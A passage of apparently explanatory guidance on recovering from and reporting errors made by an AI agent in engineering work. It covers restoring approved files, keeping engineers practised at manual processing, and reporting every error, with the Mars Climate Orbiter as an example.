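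The team then restores the last approved files and uses the record to find every later result that depended on the suspect ones. After that, people may have to finish the job by hand. They can do so only if the company has kept the written procedure up to date and some of its engineers have done the work recently.

One way to ensure this is to have people process perhaps one delivery in ten without the agent. This gives up some of the time saved but maintains their skills and produces reference answers for testing the agent. The schedule also needs room for manual work. If it is based on the agent's speed, managers will be tempted to restart the agent before anyone understands what went wrong.

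Engineers should also report the error, even if they can fix it in a minute. The Mars Climate Orbiter team discussed its odd thruster data by email instead of using the formal procedure. If an engineer corrects an agent's units without telling anyone, the next team can run into the same mistake. A useful report includes the record of the run, how somebody found the error, which checks missed it and which other jobs used the same version of the agent. Engineers should report errors that a check caught in time too, because these reports show which checks are worth keeping. Each reported error can then become a test that the agent has to pass before engineers use it again.
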